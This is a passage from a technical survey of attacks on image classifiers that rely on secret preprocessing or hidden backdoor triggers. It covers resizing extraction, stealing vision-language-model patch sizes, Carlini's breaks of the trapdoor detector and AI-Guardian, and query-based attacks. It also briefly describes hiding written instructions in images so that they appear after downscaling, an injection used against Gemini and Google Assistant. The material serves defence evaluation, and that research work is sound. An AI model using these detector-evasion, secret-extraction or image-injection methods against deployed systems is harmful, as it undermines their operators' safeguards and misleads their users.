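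JPEG compression and quantisation, which rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, need a different method because many small changes disappear in the rounding. Some label-query attacks estimate the gradient by adding random noise αu to the image many times and recording whether the label is wrong. In the Biased-Gradient Attack, the attacker puts each noisy image through the known preprocessor first, and works with the part of the noise that survives,

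v = t(x + αu) − t(x).

The estimate is the average of v/‖v‖ over all the trials, with a plus sign if the label was wrong and a minus sign if it was right. The attacker then uses the chain rule and a smooth approximation of the preprocessor to turn this into a gradient for the original image. Finally, the attacker searches for an image z that minimises

‖z − x‖² + λ‖t(z) − s′‖²,

where s′ is again the adversarial image after preprocessing. A binary search finds the smallest λ that still fools the system, at a cost of one query for each value tried.

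The table gives the average distances for untargeted HopSkipJump attacks, each with its best step size. The informed attacks are Bypassing Attacks for cropping and resizing, and Biased-Gradient Attacks for the last two rows.

| Preprocessor | Attacker unaware of it | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
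| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Once the attacker knows the preprocessor, most of the apparent protection disappears. An informed attacker needs an even smaller change to fool a classifier that uses quantisation or JPEG than to fool the classifier alone. This is probably because rounding can enlarge a change, as when a slight increase moves a value just below a threshold up a whole level.

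Knowing the preprocessor helps an attacker less when it changes the image only slightly. Targeted attacks gained nothing from this knowledge against JPEG compression at quality 100. When images were shrunk from 256 to 224 pixels with bilinear interpolation, the Bypassing Attack did worse than an uninformed attack (a distance of 6.1 against 5.1), while the Biased-Gradient Attack reached 3.4. Sitawarin and colleagues nevertheless write that the Bypassing Attack is always preferable for the sizes they tested. The gains were also smaller against neural networks that compress images. For one of them, the distance fell only from 25.1 to 15.8.

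### Hidden settings in commercial systems

Commercial operators usually don't publish their preprocessing, so their systems are a more realistic test. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) demonstrated a label-query attack that exploits weaknesses in the resizing step and the classifier together, and used it against a commercial image-analysis service. The paper deals only with resizing and gives no procedure for finding out which preprocessor the service uses.

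*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how security researchers at the company Trail of Bits identified the resizing method used by AI systems. They wanted to hide written instructions in a picture so that the text would appear only after the system had shrunk it. They needed to know both the interpolation method and the software library, because libraries implement the same method differently. To find out, they used test images with checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which each implementation distorts in its own way. This usually gave them enough information to choose a suitable attack, and they succeeded against several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant.

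In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden settings of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. These models usually cut an image into square patches of P by P pixels and convert each patch separately into a list of numbers. The attacker shows the model a grid of coloured squares and asks how many there are along one side. If every boundary between squares falls exactly between two patches, each patch contains a single colour, and the model often miscounts. The attacker gradually enlarges the squares and notes the sizes at which accuracy collapses. If the system doesn't resize the image, these sizes are multiples of P.

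Many systems first resize every image to a fixed S by S pixels, which hides the pattern. The attacker then places the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas of L by L pixels. The system shrinks everything by the factor S/L, so the collapses now come at multiples of

T = PL/S.

For example, if the canvas is 896 pixels and collapses occur at every multiple of 28, S/P must be 896/28 = 32. This fits a system that resizes to 448 pixels and uses patches of 14, but also one that resizes to 512 and uses patches of 16. To decide between them, the attacker resizes test images to each candidate size before submitting them. Resizing to the correct size adds no distortion, so the model's answers should agree more often with its answers to the unresized images.

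Hu and colleagues report that this works on the open Qwen-VL models and on GPT and Claude models. It needs many queries, since they averaged each accuracy figure over 200 images and repeated the experiments six times. It also assumes the system does not crop the image, but the attacker can check this by putting markers near the edges and asking the model whether they are visible. The attacker measures S/P directly instead of testing every possible combination, but there are still only two numbers to find.

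### Does any of this work on a random key?

Sitawarin and colleagues describe their procedure as guess-and-check. It chooses among candidates that the attacker lists beforehand, so it cannot reconstruct an arbitrary transformation. The number of queries grows with the list, from about 50 for 14 candidates to more than 600 for all sizes from 200 to 800 pixels. Listing every possible order of a shuffled block is infeasible.

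Random shuffling also defeats the check, even for a single guess. Step 3 needs two different images that become identical after preprocessing. A shuffle discards nothing, so it never makes two different images identical, and the attacker has no alteration to submit. A poster by Sitawarin and colleagues describes a simpler version of the check, in which the attacker applies the guessed preprocessor to an image before submitting it and sees whether the label changes. This works only if applying the preprocessor twice has the same effect as applying it once, which is true of resizing to a fixed size but almost never of a random shuffle. Sitawarin and colleagues also point out that other transformations can resist the check because finding two inputs with the same output can be intractable, as it is for a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to make such pairs hard to find.

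So the method defeats a company that relies on keeping its image-resizing method secret. An attacker can discover that secret through queries, so it fails Carlini and colleagues' test of nonextractability. If the company uses a common setting, this takes only about 50 queries. The results are not evidence that a randomly drawn key would also fail.

Some secrets fall in between, such as a number from a limited range. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a file classifier modelled on Google's Magika, in which the defender hides the positions from which the model reads its 1,536 bytes of input. Adversarial files made on a single substitute model with different positions transferred much less well. The attacker raised the success rate above 90%, without learning the real positions, by training up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly drawn positions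 and optimising each file against all of them together.

A large random key also avoids this kind of sampling, but an attacker may still find it piece by piece, as in the five-query example and the mosaic calculation. A shuffle is immune to guess-and-check because it ignores none of the pixels, but this is also a disadvantage for the defender. Resizing hampers an uninformed attacker because it ignores most of the pixels, so many of the attacker's changes disappear. None disappear under a shuffle, even if the attacker knows nothing about it.

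## How were defences with hidden triggers defeated?

Triggers began as a way to attack networks. Someone who tampers with a network's training can teach it to label any picture containing a particular small pattern, the trigger, as "cat", while it still labels other pictures normally. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. A defender can also plant a backdoor and use its trigger either as bait for attackers or as an addition to every incoming image. Nicholas Carlini, the first author of the 2019 guide to testing defences, broke a defence of each kind, but he extracted the secret by querying the defended model only in the second case.

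### Triggers as bait

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, call their triggers trapdoors and their method a honeypot, after the decoy computers used to attract intruders. For each class, the defender chooses a pattern Δ, such as five small squares blended faintly into the picture, and trains the network to assign that class to any image containing the pattern. An attacker who runs PGD towards "cat" should follow the gradient into this artificial shortcut and produce an image that causes much the same activity inside the network as the trigger does.

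The defender looks for that activity. Let h(x) be the list of activations just before the network's final scores. The defender averages h(x + Δ) over many images to get a signature S, and compares each incoming image with it:

cos(h(x), S) = h(x) · S / (‖h(x)‖ ‖S‖).

This cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The system rejects any image whose similarity is above a threshold. The defender sets the threshold so that only a small share of ordinary images, typically 5%, are rejected.

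With every class protected, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from each of six standard attacks, on four image collections. The networks lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) supports the underlying idea. It reports that adversarial examples for a backdoored model have similar features to images containing the trigger.

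Shan and colleagues also considered attackers who knew about the trapdoors. Some queried the model and trained a substitute on its answers, but the substitute inherited the trapdoors, and the detector caught over 95% of the resulting examples. Others made adversarial examples on the network from before the trapdoors were added, and at most 3% of these fooled the protected network.

Shan and colleagues proved that an adversarial example whose features resemble the trigger's will succeed. The defence also needs the converse, that every successful adversarial example must resemble the trigger, and they acknowledge that their proof does not establish this. An attacker could therefore look for a successful example that doesn't resemble the trigger.

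### How Carlini avoided the trapdoors

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, did exactly that. He had white-box access, and at first he also used the signature. He looked for a change δ within 8/255 that made

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ cos(h(x + δ), S)

as large as possible. The first term rewards a wrong label and the second penalises resemblance to the trapdoor. After trial and error, he set the weight λ to 8.

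A hundred gradient steps lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random adversarial example than to a random clean image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why it worked for him.

A fixed λ wastes effort, because the attacker may keep improving one term when only the other still needs work. Carlini's improved attack alternates. If the network already gives a wrong label, the attacker takes a step that makes the image less suspicious. If the label is still correct, the attacker takes a step that raises the classification loss, but first removes the part that would affect the detector. With gₓ as the gradient of the classification loss and g_d as the gradient of the detector's similarity score, the remaining direction is

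gₓ − (gₓ · g_d / ‖g_d‖²) g_d.

For two pixels with gₓ = (3, 1) and g_d = (2, 0), this gives (0, 1). The attacker changes only the second pixel, because changing the first would set off the detector. This attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02, which means the detector nearly always scored adversarial examples as less suspicious than ordinary photographs.

The defence was also supposed to resist an attacker who had the network but not the signature. Carlini estimated the signature by making a batch of adversarial examples in the usual way and averaging their activations. The estimate is good because the defence works only if the activations of such examples resemble the signature. He then ran the same attack with the estimate in place of the real signature. A more effective trapdoor would make the estimate more accurate.

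Carlini had contacted Shan and colleagues after a conference accepted their paper, and they amended the defence before the final version came out in 2020. The new detector compares only a random sample of the activations, and the defender can change the sample at any time. Each class can also have several trapdoors. In tests on MNIST, sampling 5% of the activations cut the known-signature attack's success rate from nearly 90% to 40%. When each class also had several trapdoors, the estimated-signature attack succeeded less than 40% of the time. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and wrote that the trapdoors still had significant vulnerabilities.

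Carlini did not test the amended version in his 2020 paper. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, describes the defence with its random sampling and attacks it using the original pre-trained CIFAR-10 models. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, the attack succeeded every time, whereas the defenders had reported a 2% success rate. Even a detector that rejected half of all clean images would have missed over 90% of the attacks. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

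In all these attacks, the attacker had the network's weights, and Bryniarski and colleagues also assumed direct access to the detector. The results show that adversarial examples exist outside the trapdoors and that gradient descent can find them, but not how well the defence would work if the defender kept the whole system on a server.

### How AI-Guardian uses its trigger

*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) builds on the observation that when an image contains both an adversarial change and a backdoor trigger, the network usually responds to the trigger. The server therefore adds a secret trigger to every image, which is meant to override any change an attacker has made.

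An ordinary backdoor would make the classifier useless, because it sends every picture with the trigger to the same class. Zhu and colleagues instead train a "bijection backdoor", in which the trigger maps each class to a different one. A handwritten 3 with the trigger might be classified as an 8, and a 5 as a 2. The server stores this mapping and uses it to translate the answer back.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, describes the secret as three objects:

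- a mask M, which has a 1 for each pixel that the server keeps and a 0 for each pixel that it overwrites
- a pattern Z, which supplies the replacement values
- a permutation P, which determines the class that the trigger turns each class into.

The transformation, calculated separately for each pixel, is

t(x) = Mx + (1 − M)Z.

If a four-pixel image is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7), the mask is (1, 0, 1, 1) and the second value of Z is 0.6, the classifier receives (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7). The defender trains one network f to do two jobs, so that f(x) = y for an ordinary image and f(t(x)) = P(y) for an image with the trigger. The defended model is then

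g(x) = P⁻¹(f(t(x))),

where P⁻¹ undoes the permutation. The defender also trains the network on adversarial examples made against an earlier version of it.

Zhu and colleagues report that AI-Guardian reduced the average success rate of adversarial attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, while lowering clean accuracy by 0.9% and making predictions take 0.36% longer. They list as limitations that the owner must store the trigger securely and that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

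They also report that existing tools for finding backdoors could not recover their trigger. One of these, Neural Cleanse, looks for a few classes that behave differently from the rest. Shan and colleagues had already pointed out that it cannot detect backdoors affecting more than 36% of the classes, and AI-Guardian's backdoor affects all of them. Neural Cleanse's failure is therefore weak evidence that the trigger is hard to find.

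### Extracting the three secrets

Carlini had the language model GPT-4 write the attack code. Like AI-Guardian's designers, he assumed that the attacker has the network f and can compute its gradients. He also assumed that the attacker can submit images to the defended model g and read the score for every class, but doesn't know M, Z or P. A company could create this situation by publishing f for general use and offering the protected version as a service.

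The server overwrites the masked pixels, so changing one of them cannot affect the scores. To find the mask, the attacker submits an all-black image, and then one image for each pixel in which only that pixel is white. If an image gets exactly the same scores as the all-black one, its white pixel is masked. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.

The attacker can recover the permutation P without querying g. Because the defender trained f to classify a 3 with the trigger as an 8, f contains a shortcut from 3 to 8, much like the trapdoors in the honeypot defence. For each ordered pair of classes, the attacker searches for a single change that moves images of the first class into the second, and stops after ten gradient steps. With so few steps, the search usually succeeds only where training has left a shortcut, so the easiest target for each class is its partner under P.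 With ten classes, this takes 90 short searches, although there are 3,628,800 possible permutations.

**The pattern.** The attacker now knows M and P, and looks for a pattern Z′ that reproduces the answers already received. This means minimising the average of

‖g(x) − P⁻¹(f(Mx + (1 − M)Z′))‖

over the submitted images. The first term is a recorded answer. The attacker can calculate the second term and its gradient from f, and can therefore adjust Z′ by gradient descent without knowing anything about the inside of g. Each answer contains ten scores, so Carlini estimates that 78 queries are enough for MNIST. The 785 answers from the first stage already cover this.

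The one-score example from the earlier section shows how the same answers can reveal both the mask and the pattern. The attacker knows that

f(z) = 0.9z₁ − 0.4z₂ + 0.2z₃ + 0.7z₄ + 0.1.

This time the defender overwrites the second pixel with 0.6 instead of shuffling the pixels. Because there is only one score, there is no permutation to undo.

| Image submitted | Score returned | Change from the black image |
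|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.14 | – |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.14 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Only the second pixel has no effect, so it must be the masked one. The black image's score then gives 0.1 − 0.4Z₂ = −0.14, so Z₂ = 0.6. Carlini needed gradient descent for this last step because a neural network is not linear.

The order of the stages matters, because Carlini's first attempt to recover the pattern failed when he had not yet found the permutation. A later attempt worked without gradients but needed hundreds of thousands of queries, so access to f saved the attacker many queries.

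### What was left of the defence

Carlini tested each stage on 100 networks trained with different random secrets. He recovered the mask and the permutation perfectly every time, and the pattern exactly after rounding. An attacker who has all three secrets can write out all of g and run PGD on it, as on any other white-box model. With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the complete attack made the networks assign over 90% of images to a wrong class chosen beforehand, and reduced every network's accuracy to 0%.

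Carlini then attacked the models that Zhu and colleagues had released. The targeted attack succeeded on 92% of images, and accuracy again fell to 0%. In his introduction, however, he writes that the attack cut AI-Guardian's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%.

The 92% success rate and the 0% accuracy appear to measure different things. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model puts the image in the class the attacker chose. If the attacker wants a 3 to become a 7 and the model calls it a 9, the attack has failed, but the model is still wrong. Carlini does not explain the 8% of attacks that failed, but if they all ended this way, the two figures are consistent. Robust accuracy counts only correct labels, so 0% is the figure to compare with other defences.

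AI-Guardian also fails both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a legitimate secret. An attacker can extract the secret through queries, and it is not easy to replace because the defender must retrain the network to recognise a new trigger. Carlini adds that the designers never defined the set of possible triggers and only advised users to try different patterns.

### Warning signs in the original tests

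Carlini writes that he chose AI-Guardian partly because it was obviously insecure, although a leading security conference had accepted it. Some of the published results could not have been right. In one test, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 2.0, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet their reported success rate never exceeded 30%. A change of 1.0 is enough to replace any image with any other. An attacker could swap a picture of a 3 for a real picture of a 7, and a classifier that works on clean images would call it a 7. The attack algorithms must have failed to find an easy solution.

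In another test, the attacker succeeded less than 15% of the time, even though they could replace the central 90% of the image. Carlini concedes that this result is mathematically possible, but it would require the network to recognise objects from the edges of the image alone.

On MNIST, one attack also succeeded less often when it was allowed to make larger changes. It succeeded 20% of the time when it could change pixels by up to 0.75, but less than 10% of the time when the limit was 1.0. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so a properly run attack should do at least as well with the larger limit. When it does worse, the usual explanation is that the attack is getting stuck.

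The designers had also not tried to extract the trigger by querying the defended model, or to build adversarial examples that worked across many possible triggers. According to Carlini, they argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get the trigger. He needed only the server's answers and the network they assumed the attacker would have.

### Would hidden scores or a different trigger have helped?

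AI-Guardian's designers acknowledge that Carlini's attack defeats their defence. But they reply that real services often hide their scores, that the mask had a small key space, and that a trigger inside the network would resist the attack.

Hiding the scores would block the attack as Carlini carried it out. But the attacker could use the unstable pairs that Sitawarin and colleagues describe, which are almost identical images on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The attacker makes the same large change to one pixel in both images. If that pixel is masked, neither label changes. If it isn't, the change will usually push both images to the same side of the boundary, so one label will flip. This takes two queries per pixel, or 1,568 for MNIST, plus about 40 to find the pair.

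Recovering the pattern would take more queries. At a boundary, the two leading classes have almost equal scores, so each unstable pair gives the attacker one equation for the unknown pixel values. Even if all 784 values were unknown, 784 pairs at 40 queries each would take about 31,000 queries. These are estimates, not experimental results, and fitting the pattern to such equations might be difficult in practice. The permutation stage would not change, because it uses only f. Carlini also mentions, without giving figures, another attack that worked well, though not as well as the one he published. Hiding the scores could not have stopped this attack, because it makes no queries to the defended model.

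The size of the key space matters much less than the reply suggests. If the defender can mask any combination of the 784 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible masks, but Carlini's method finds the right one in 785 queries. Each additional pixel doubles the number of masks but requires only one more query.

A mask with fractional values would be a more useful change. If the server blended each pixel with the pattern instead of overwriting it, every pixel would affect the scores, and the test for masked pixels would fail. The attacker could still try to fit M and Z together by gradient descent. That would double the unknowns to 1,568, and at ten scores per answer, about 157 queries would supply enough equations. An experiment would be needed to show whether gradient descent would find the right solution.

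Moving the trigger inside the network is the most promising of the three ideas. The server would run the first few layers, alter some of their output, and pass the result to the remaining layers. Each internal value depends on many pixels, so lighting up one pixel at a time would no longer isolate the part that the server overwrites. The shortcut that revealed the permutation might also be harder to reach by changing pixels.

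But an attacker who has f can calculate the first layers' output for any image. The attacker therefore knows the input to the secret step and sees the final scores, as in Carlini's third stage. Gradient descent could search for the internal trigger just as it searched for Z. To support the claim, the designers would need to show that this search fails when the attacker has both f and the scores.

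Keeping f private might hinder the attacker more than any of these changes. Without f's weights, the attacker could still find the mask from the answers, but could not run the permutation stage or compute the gradients for the pattern. However, AI-Guardian claims protection even when the attacker has f, so that claim cannot be defended by keeping f secret.

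## Can an attack succeed without recovering the secret?

An attack can succeed without the key, because the attacker only needs a small change to an image that makes the defended model g give a wrong label. With the key fixed inside it, g is an image classifier like any other, so the attacker can search for its adversarial examples without working out which part of an answer comes from f and which from t. An attacker who does recover the key can run PGD on g as if it had no secret.

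*SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the classifier. Some query the target, some transfer adversarial examples from a substitute model, and some do both.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the defended model returns scores, the attacker can calculate the loss L(g(x), y) for any image. Raising one pixel value by a small amount h then gives one component of the gradient:

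∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(g(x + heᵢ), y) − L(g(x), y)] / h,

where eᵢ has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. This is called a finite difference. To see why the key doesn't matter, take a score from a model that shuffles its input with a matrix P. By the chain rule,

∇g(x) = Pᵀ∇f(Px).

An attacker who starts from f needs P to calculate the right-hand side. An attacker can instead use finite differences to measure the left-hand side directly, with every component already in the order of the original image.

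In the earlier four-pixel example, the attacker needed the formula for f to work out the secret order from five scores. Without the formula, the attacker can still use the same scores to compute the gradient of g, which is (0.2, 0.9, 0.7, −0.4). Suppose the attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by at most 0.1. Lowering the first three pixels and raising the fourth, each by 0.1, reduces the score by 0.22, which is also the largest reduction possible for an attacker who knows the secret order.

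At 3,073 queries per gradient, 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 image would take more than 300,000. SPSA, the query attack that AprilPyone and Kiya used, is cheaper because it changes all the pixels at once. The attacker draws a list v of random +1s and −1s and calculates

v · [L(g(x + δv), y) − L(g(x − δv), y)] / 2δ.

This takes two queries, however large the image. If G is the true gradient, the i-th component of the estimate is approximately

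Gᵢ + vᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Gⱼvⱼ.

The second term is noise from the other pixels. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so it shrinks when the attacker averages over many random lists.

Other attacks search at random instead of estimating a gradient. In the Square Attack, the attacker recolours a randomly placed square within the permitted bound, keeps the change if the loss rises, and tries another square. Suya and colleagues report that random searches like this tend to work better under a fixed ℓ∞ bound, while gradient estimates work better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change.

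### Attacking with labels alone

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) introduced the Boundary Attack, the label-query method described earlier, in which the attacker moves a misclassified image towards the original and rejects any step that restores the correct label. The researchers tried it on two systems from the company Clarifai without access to their internal workings.

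The Boundary Attack wastes many queries because the attacker learns little from a rejected step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures as well:

1. Start with an image that the model gets wrong, such as the original mixed with random noise.
2. Search along the straight line between this image and the original, halving the interval each time, to find a point z just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.
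3. Submit B copies of z, each altered slightly in a random direction u. Let φ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and calculate the average (1/B) Σ φ(z + δu)u.
4. Move z in this direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and return to step 2.

The average in step 3 approximates the direction that leads most directly into the region of wrong labels. Suppose an image has two pixels and that direction is (0.8, 0.6). If the attacker tries (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the first two give wrong labels and the last two give right ones. The average is (0.5, 0.5), which is about eight degrees from (0.8, 0.6).

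Chen and colleagues use 100 copies in the first round and more in later rounds. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about 70% of their adversarial examples were within 8/255 of the original after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. On ImageNet, the median change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. The usual bound is 4/255, or about 0.016. Targeted attacks were much harder, with a median change on ImageNet of 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

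Later researchers have concentrated on reducing the number of queries. To choose between two possible directions of change, earlier attacks located the boundary precisely along each one. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) instead tests both directions at the same strength and adjusts that strength until only one fools the model, which takes four queries on average. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a method that outperformed 13 earlier attacks. Existing attacks still often start in directions that are hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

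These figures are for models without a secret transformation, but for a shuffle, we can calculate how many extra queries the key costs the attacker. HopSkipJump draws its directions u uniformly from a sphere, and shuffling the entries of u gives another uniformly random direction. Since

g(z + δu) = f(Pz + δPu),

the attacker gets answers with the same probabilities as someone querying f directly on shuffled images. The other steps use straight lines and distances, which a shuffle preserves. The attack therefore needs the same number of queries on average, whether or not the attacker knows the key. The same reasoning applies to SPSA and to bit flipping. It doesn't apply to the Square Attack, because a shuffle can break up the squares.

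### What happened when attackers queried keyed models

AprilPyone and Kiya's original tests allowed SPSA to query their keyed models, but only on images transformed with a wrong key. In *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), they removed this restriction and let the attacker see the answers ordinary users would get. They write that key-based defences are not effective enough against gradient-free attacks, which do not require the key.

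The table gives their attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255. NATTACK is a score-query attack that learns a probability distribution whose samples are likely to be adversarial examples.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | SPSA (%) | NATTACK (%) | Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.45 | 100.00 | 99.64 | 99.19 |
| Taran and colleagues' full shuffle | 65.16 | 99.70 | 99.40 | 98.80 |
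| Shuffle in 4 by 4 blocks | 91.84 | 99.71 | 99.90 | 98.86 |
| A fast form of adversarial training | 83.80 | 33.47 | 40.06 | 33.50 |

The two keyed models did no better than an undefended model. AprilPyone and Kiya write that black-box attacks "completely defeated" the keyed models, and they propose a voting ensemble of models with different keys instead.

Comparing these results with the earlier ones is close to a controlled experiment, because the two papers report the same clean accuracy for the block-shuffled model and use the same SPSA settings. The attacker did not know the key in either case. SPSA succeeded on 3.00% of images when the attacker saw answers under a wrong key, and on 99.71% when the answers were under the correct key. NATTACK's success rate rose from 0.20% to 99.90%, even though AprilPyone and Kiya cut its rounds from 500 to 100.

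Both attacks used a moderate number of queries. The Square Attack used 2,000, and NATTACK used up to 30,000 because it evaluates 300 images in each of its 100 rounds. Both need the model's output scores. AprilPyone and Kiya did not run a label-query attack, although the calculation for HopSkipJump gives no reason to expect the key to stop one. They tested these attacks only against shuffling, not against bit flipping or FFX encryption.

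In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022) ran the Square Attack, using the correct key, on a network trained on block-shuffled images, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They were mainly studying transfer between models and don't comment on this figure. But the Square Attack needs only the model's output scores, so an outsider who could query the model for them could have done the same without the key.

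### Why failed gradient attacks are weak evidence

The earlier result of 3% was a case of gradient masking, which had already misled many designers of defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong, random or numerically unusable. They defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

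Their best-known technique applies to defences that include a step with no useful gradient, such as a preprocessor that rounds every pixel value to one decimal place. A small change to a pixel usually has no effect (0.37 and 0.38 both become 0.4), so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But over larger changes, the output rises with the input at a slope of about 1.

An attacker calculates a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the model to get its answer, and the backward pass works back from the answer to the pixels. Athalye and colleagues use the real preprocessor in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If t(x) is close to x, the approximation can simply be the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged:

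∇ₓ f(t(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = t(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still works over many steps. One of the seven defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 became 1111110000. The defence kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack at a bound of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% with an attack that used a smooth ramp in place of the jump from zero to one.

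AprilPyone and Kiya argue that their defence is different because a keyed transformation makes the image look quite unlike the original. They are right that the identity function would approximate a shuffle poorly. An attacker without the key also can't run the forward pass correctly. Rusu and colleagues' bypass attack avoids both problems by replacing the transformation in both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues had found this much less effective than replacing it only in the backward pass, but the bypass attack still reduced a block-shuffled model's accuracy to 0%.

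Query attacks avoid the problem because they need no backward pass. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, since the white-box attacker knows more. This happened with the block-shuffled model, where PGD with the weights but a wrong key succeeded on 3.3% of images, and the Square Attack, without the weights, succeeded on 98.86%.

We should also expect a low figure for PGD from a model with no robustness. The attacker follows a gradient calculated for the wrong pixel order, so the deployed network receives a perturbation much like random noise. Ordinary classifiers usually tolerate random noise of up to 8/255, although they fail against a well-chosen change of the same size. The test therefore shows that the attacker lacked the correct gradient, which the designers had already assumed. It can't show whether adversarial examples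 exist, because that depends only on g and the permitted distance.

Athalye and colleagues also think any convincing test should let the attacker query the defended model. AprilPyone and Kiya allowed this only in their second paper.

### Examples made on a substitute model

An attacker using a transfer attack may not need to query the target. Results for keyed models vary widely. In AprilPyone and Kiya's tests, adversarial examples made on substitute models with other keys succeeded at most 6.41% of the time.

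Tanaka and colleagues also tried a substitute with no key. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, attacked it with an improved version of PGD at a bound of 8/255, and submitted the resulting adversarial examples to keyed networks with the same architecture. The table shows how often these examples succeeded.

| Target's transformation | 4 by 4 blocks (%) | 8 by 8 blocks (%) | 16 by 16 blocks (%) |
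|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 99.29 | 95.76 | 56.04 |
| Bit flipping | 99.22 | 99.38 | 88.08 |
| FFX encryption | 81.81 | 63.34 | 24.37 |

By comparison, the same examples fooled a deeper undefended network of the same type 97.08% of the time, and an undefended network of a very different type 32.16%. The key for 4 by 4 shuffling therefore gave no more protection than switching to another undefended network.

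The choice of attack also mattered. Examples from FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, fooled the network that used 4 by 4 shuffling only 1.41% of the time. These examples barely cross the substitute's decision boundary, so a slight difference between the two models is enough to make them fail.

The very high success rates probably depend on how Tanaka and colleagues prepared the images. They enlarged each CIFAR-10 picture from 32 to 224 pixels a side, so each original pixel became about seven pixels wide. The pixels in a 4 by 4 block are therefore nearly the same colour, and shuffling them mostly mixes up red, green and blue. Shuffling 16 by 16 blocks disturbs more of the picture, and the success rate falls. MaungMaung and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, which have real detail inside each block, and reported that adversarial examples from an unkeyed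 public model were ineffective.

Surprisingly, a keyed substitute did much worse than an unkeyed one. When the substitute and the target both used 4 by 4 shuffling but had different keys, the success rate was 25.84%. Tanaka and colleagues don't explain why. The keyed substitute may produce changes that vary sharply within a block, which the target's key then puts in the wrong order. An unkeyed network's changes may be smoother and survive the shuffle better. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites the reduced transfer between keys as an advantage of pixel shuffling. That is reasonable if every attacker has only a keyed substitute, but Tanaka and colleagues' attacker did better without a key.

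An attacker with query access can also combine the methods. Suya and colleagues describe attacks that use a substitute's adversarial examples as starting points for a query attack, and others that improve the substitute by training it on the target's outputs. If the target has a secret transformation, a substitute trained this way learns to imitate f and t together. With a transfer rate of 25%, the attacker would save queries on a quarter of the images and use the query attack on the rest.

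### Transformations that slow the search

Query access lets the attacker search for adversarial examples of g, but it doesn't guarantee that any exist within the bound. If a transformation removed them all, no search would succeed. Shuffling and bit flipping remove none because they preserve distances. Other transformations can make the attacker use larger changes. Sitawarin and colleagues measured a sevenfold increase in the size of the change when an attacker didn't know about a resizing step.

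If the change to an image must stay within a fixed bound, an attack that needs a larger change fails. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ change after 20,000 queries was 0.005, within the bound of 8/255, or 0.031. If a transformation made every change seven times larger, the median would be 0.035, and more than half of the attacks would fail. However, by identifying the preprocessor, Sitawarin and colleagues eliminated most of the increase they measured. In such cases, recovering the secret still helps, even though the attacker could search without it.

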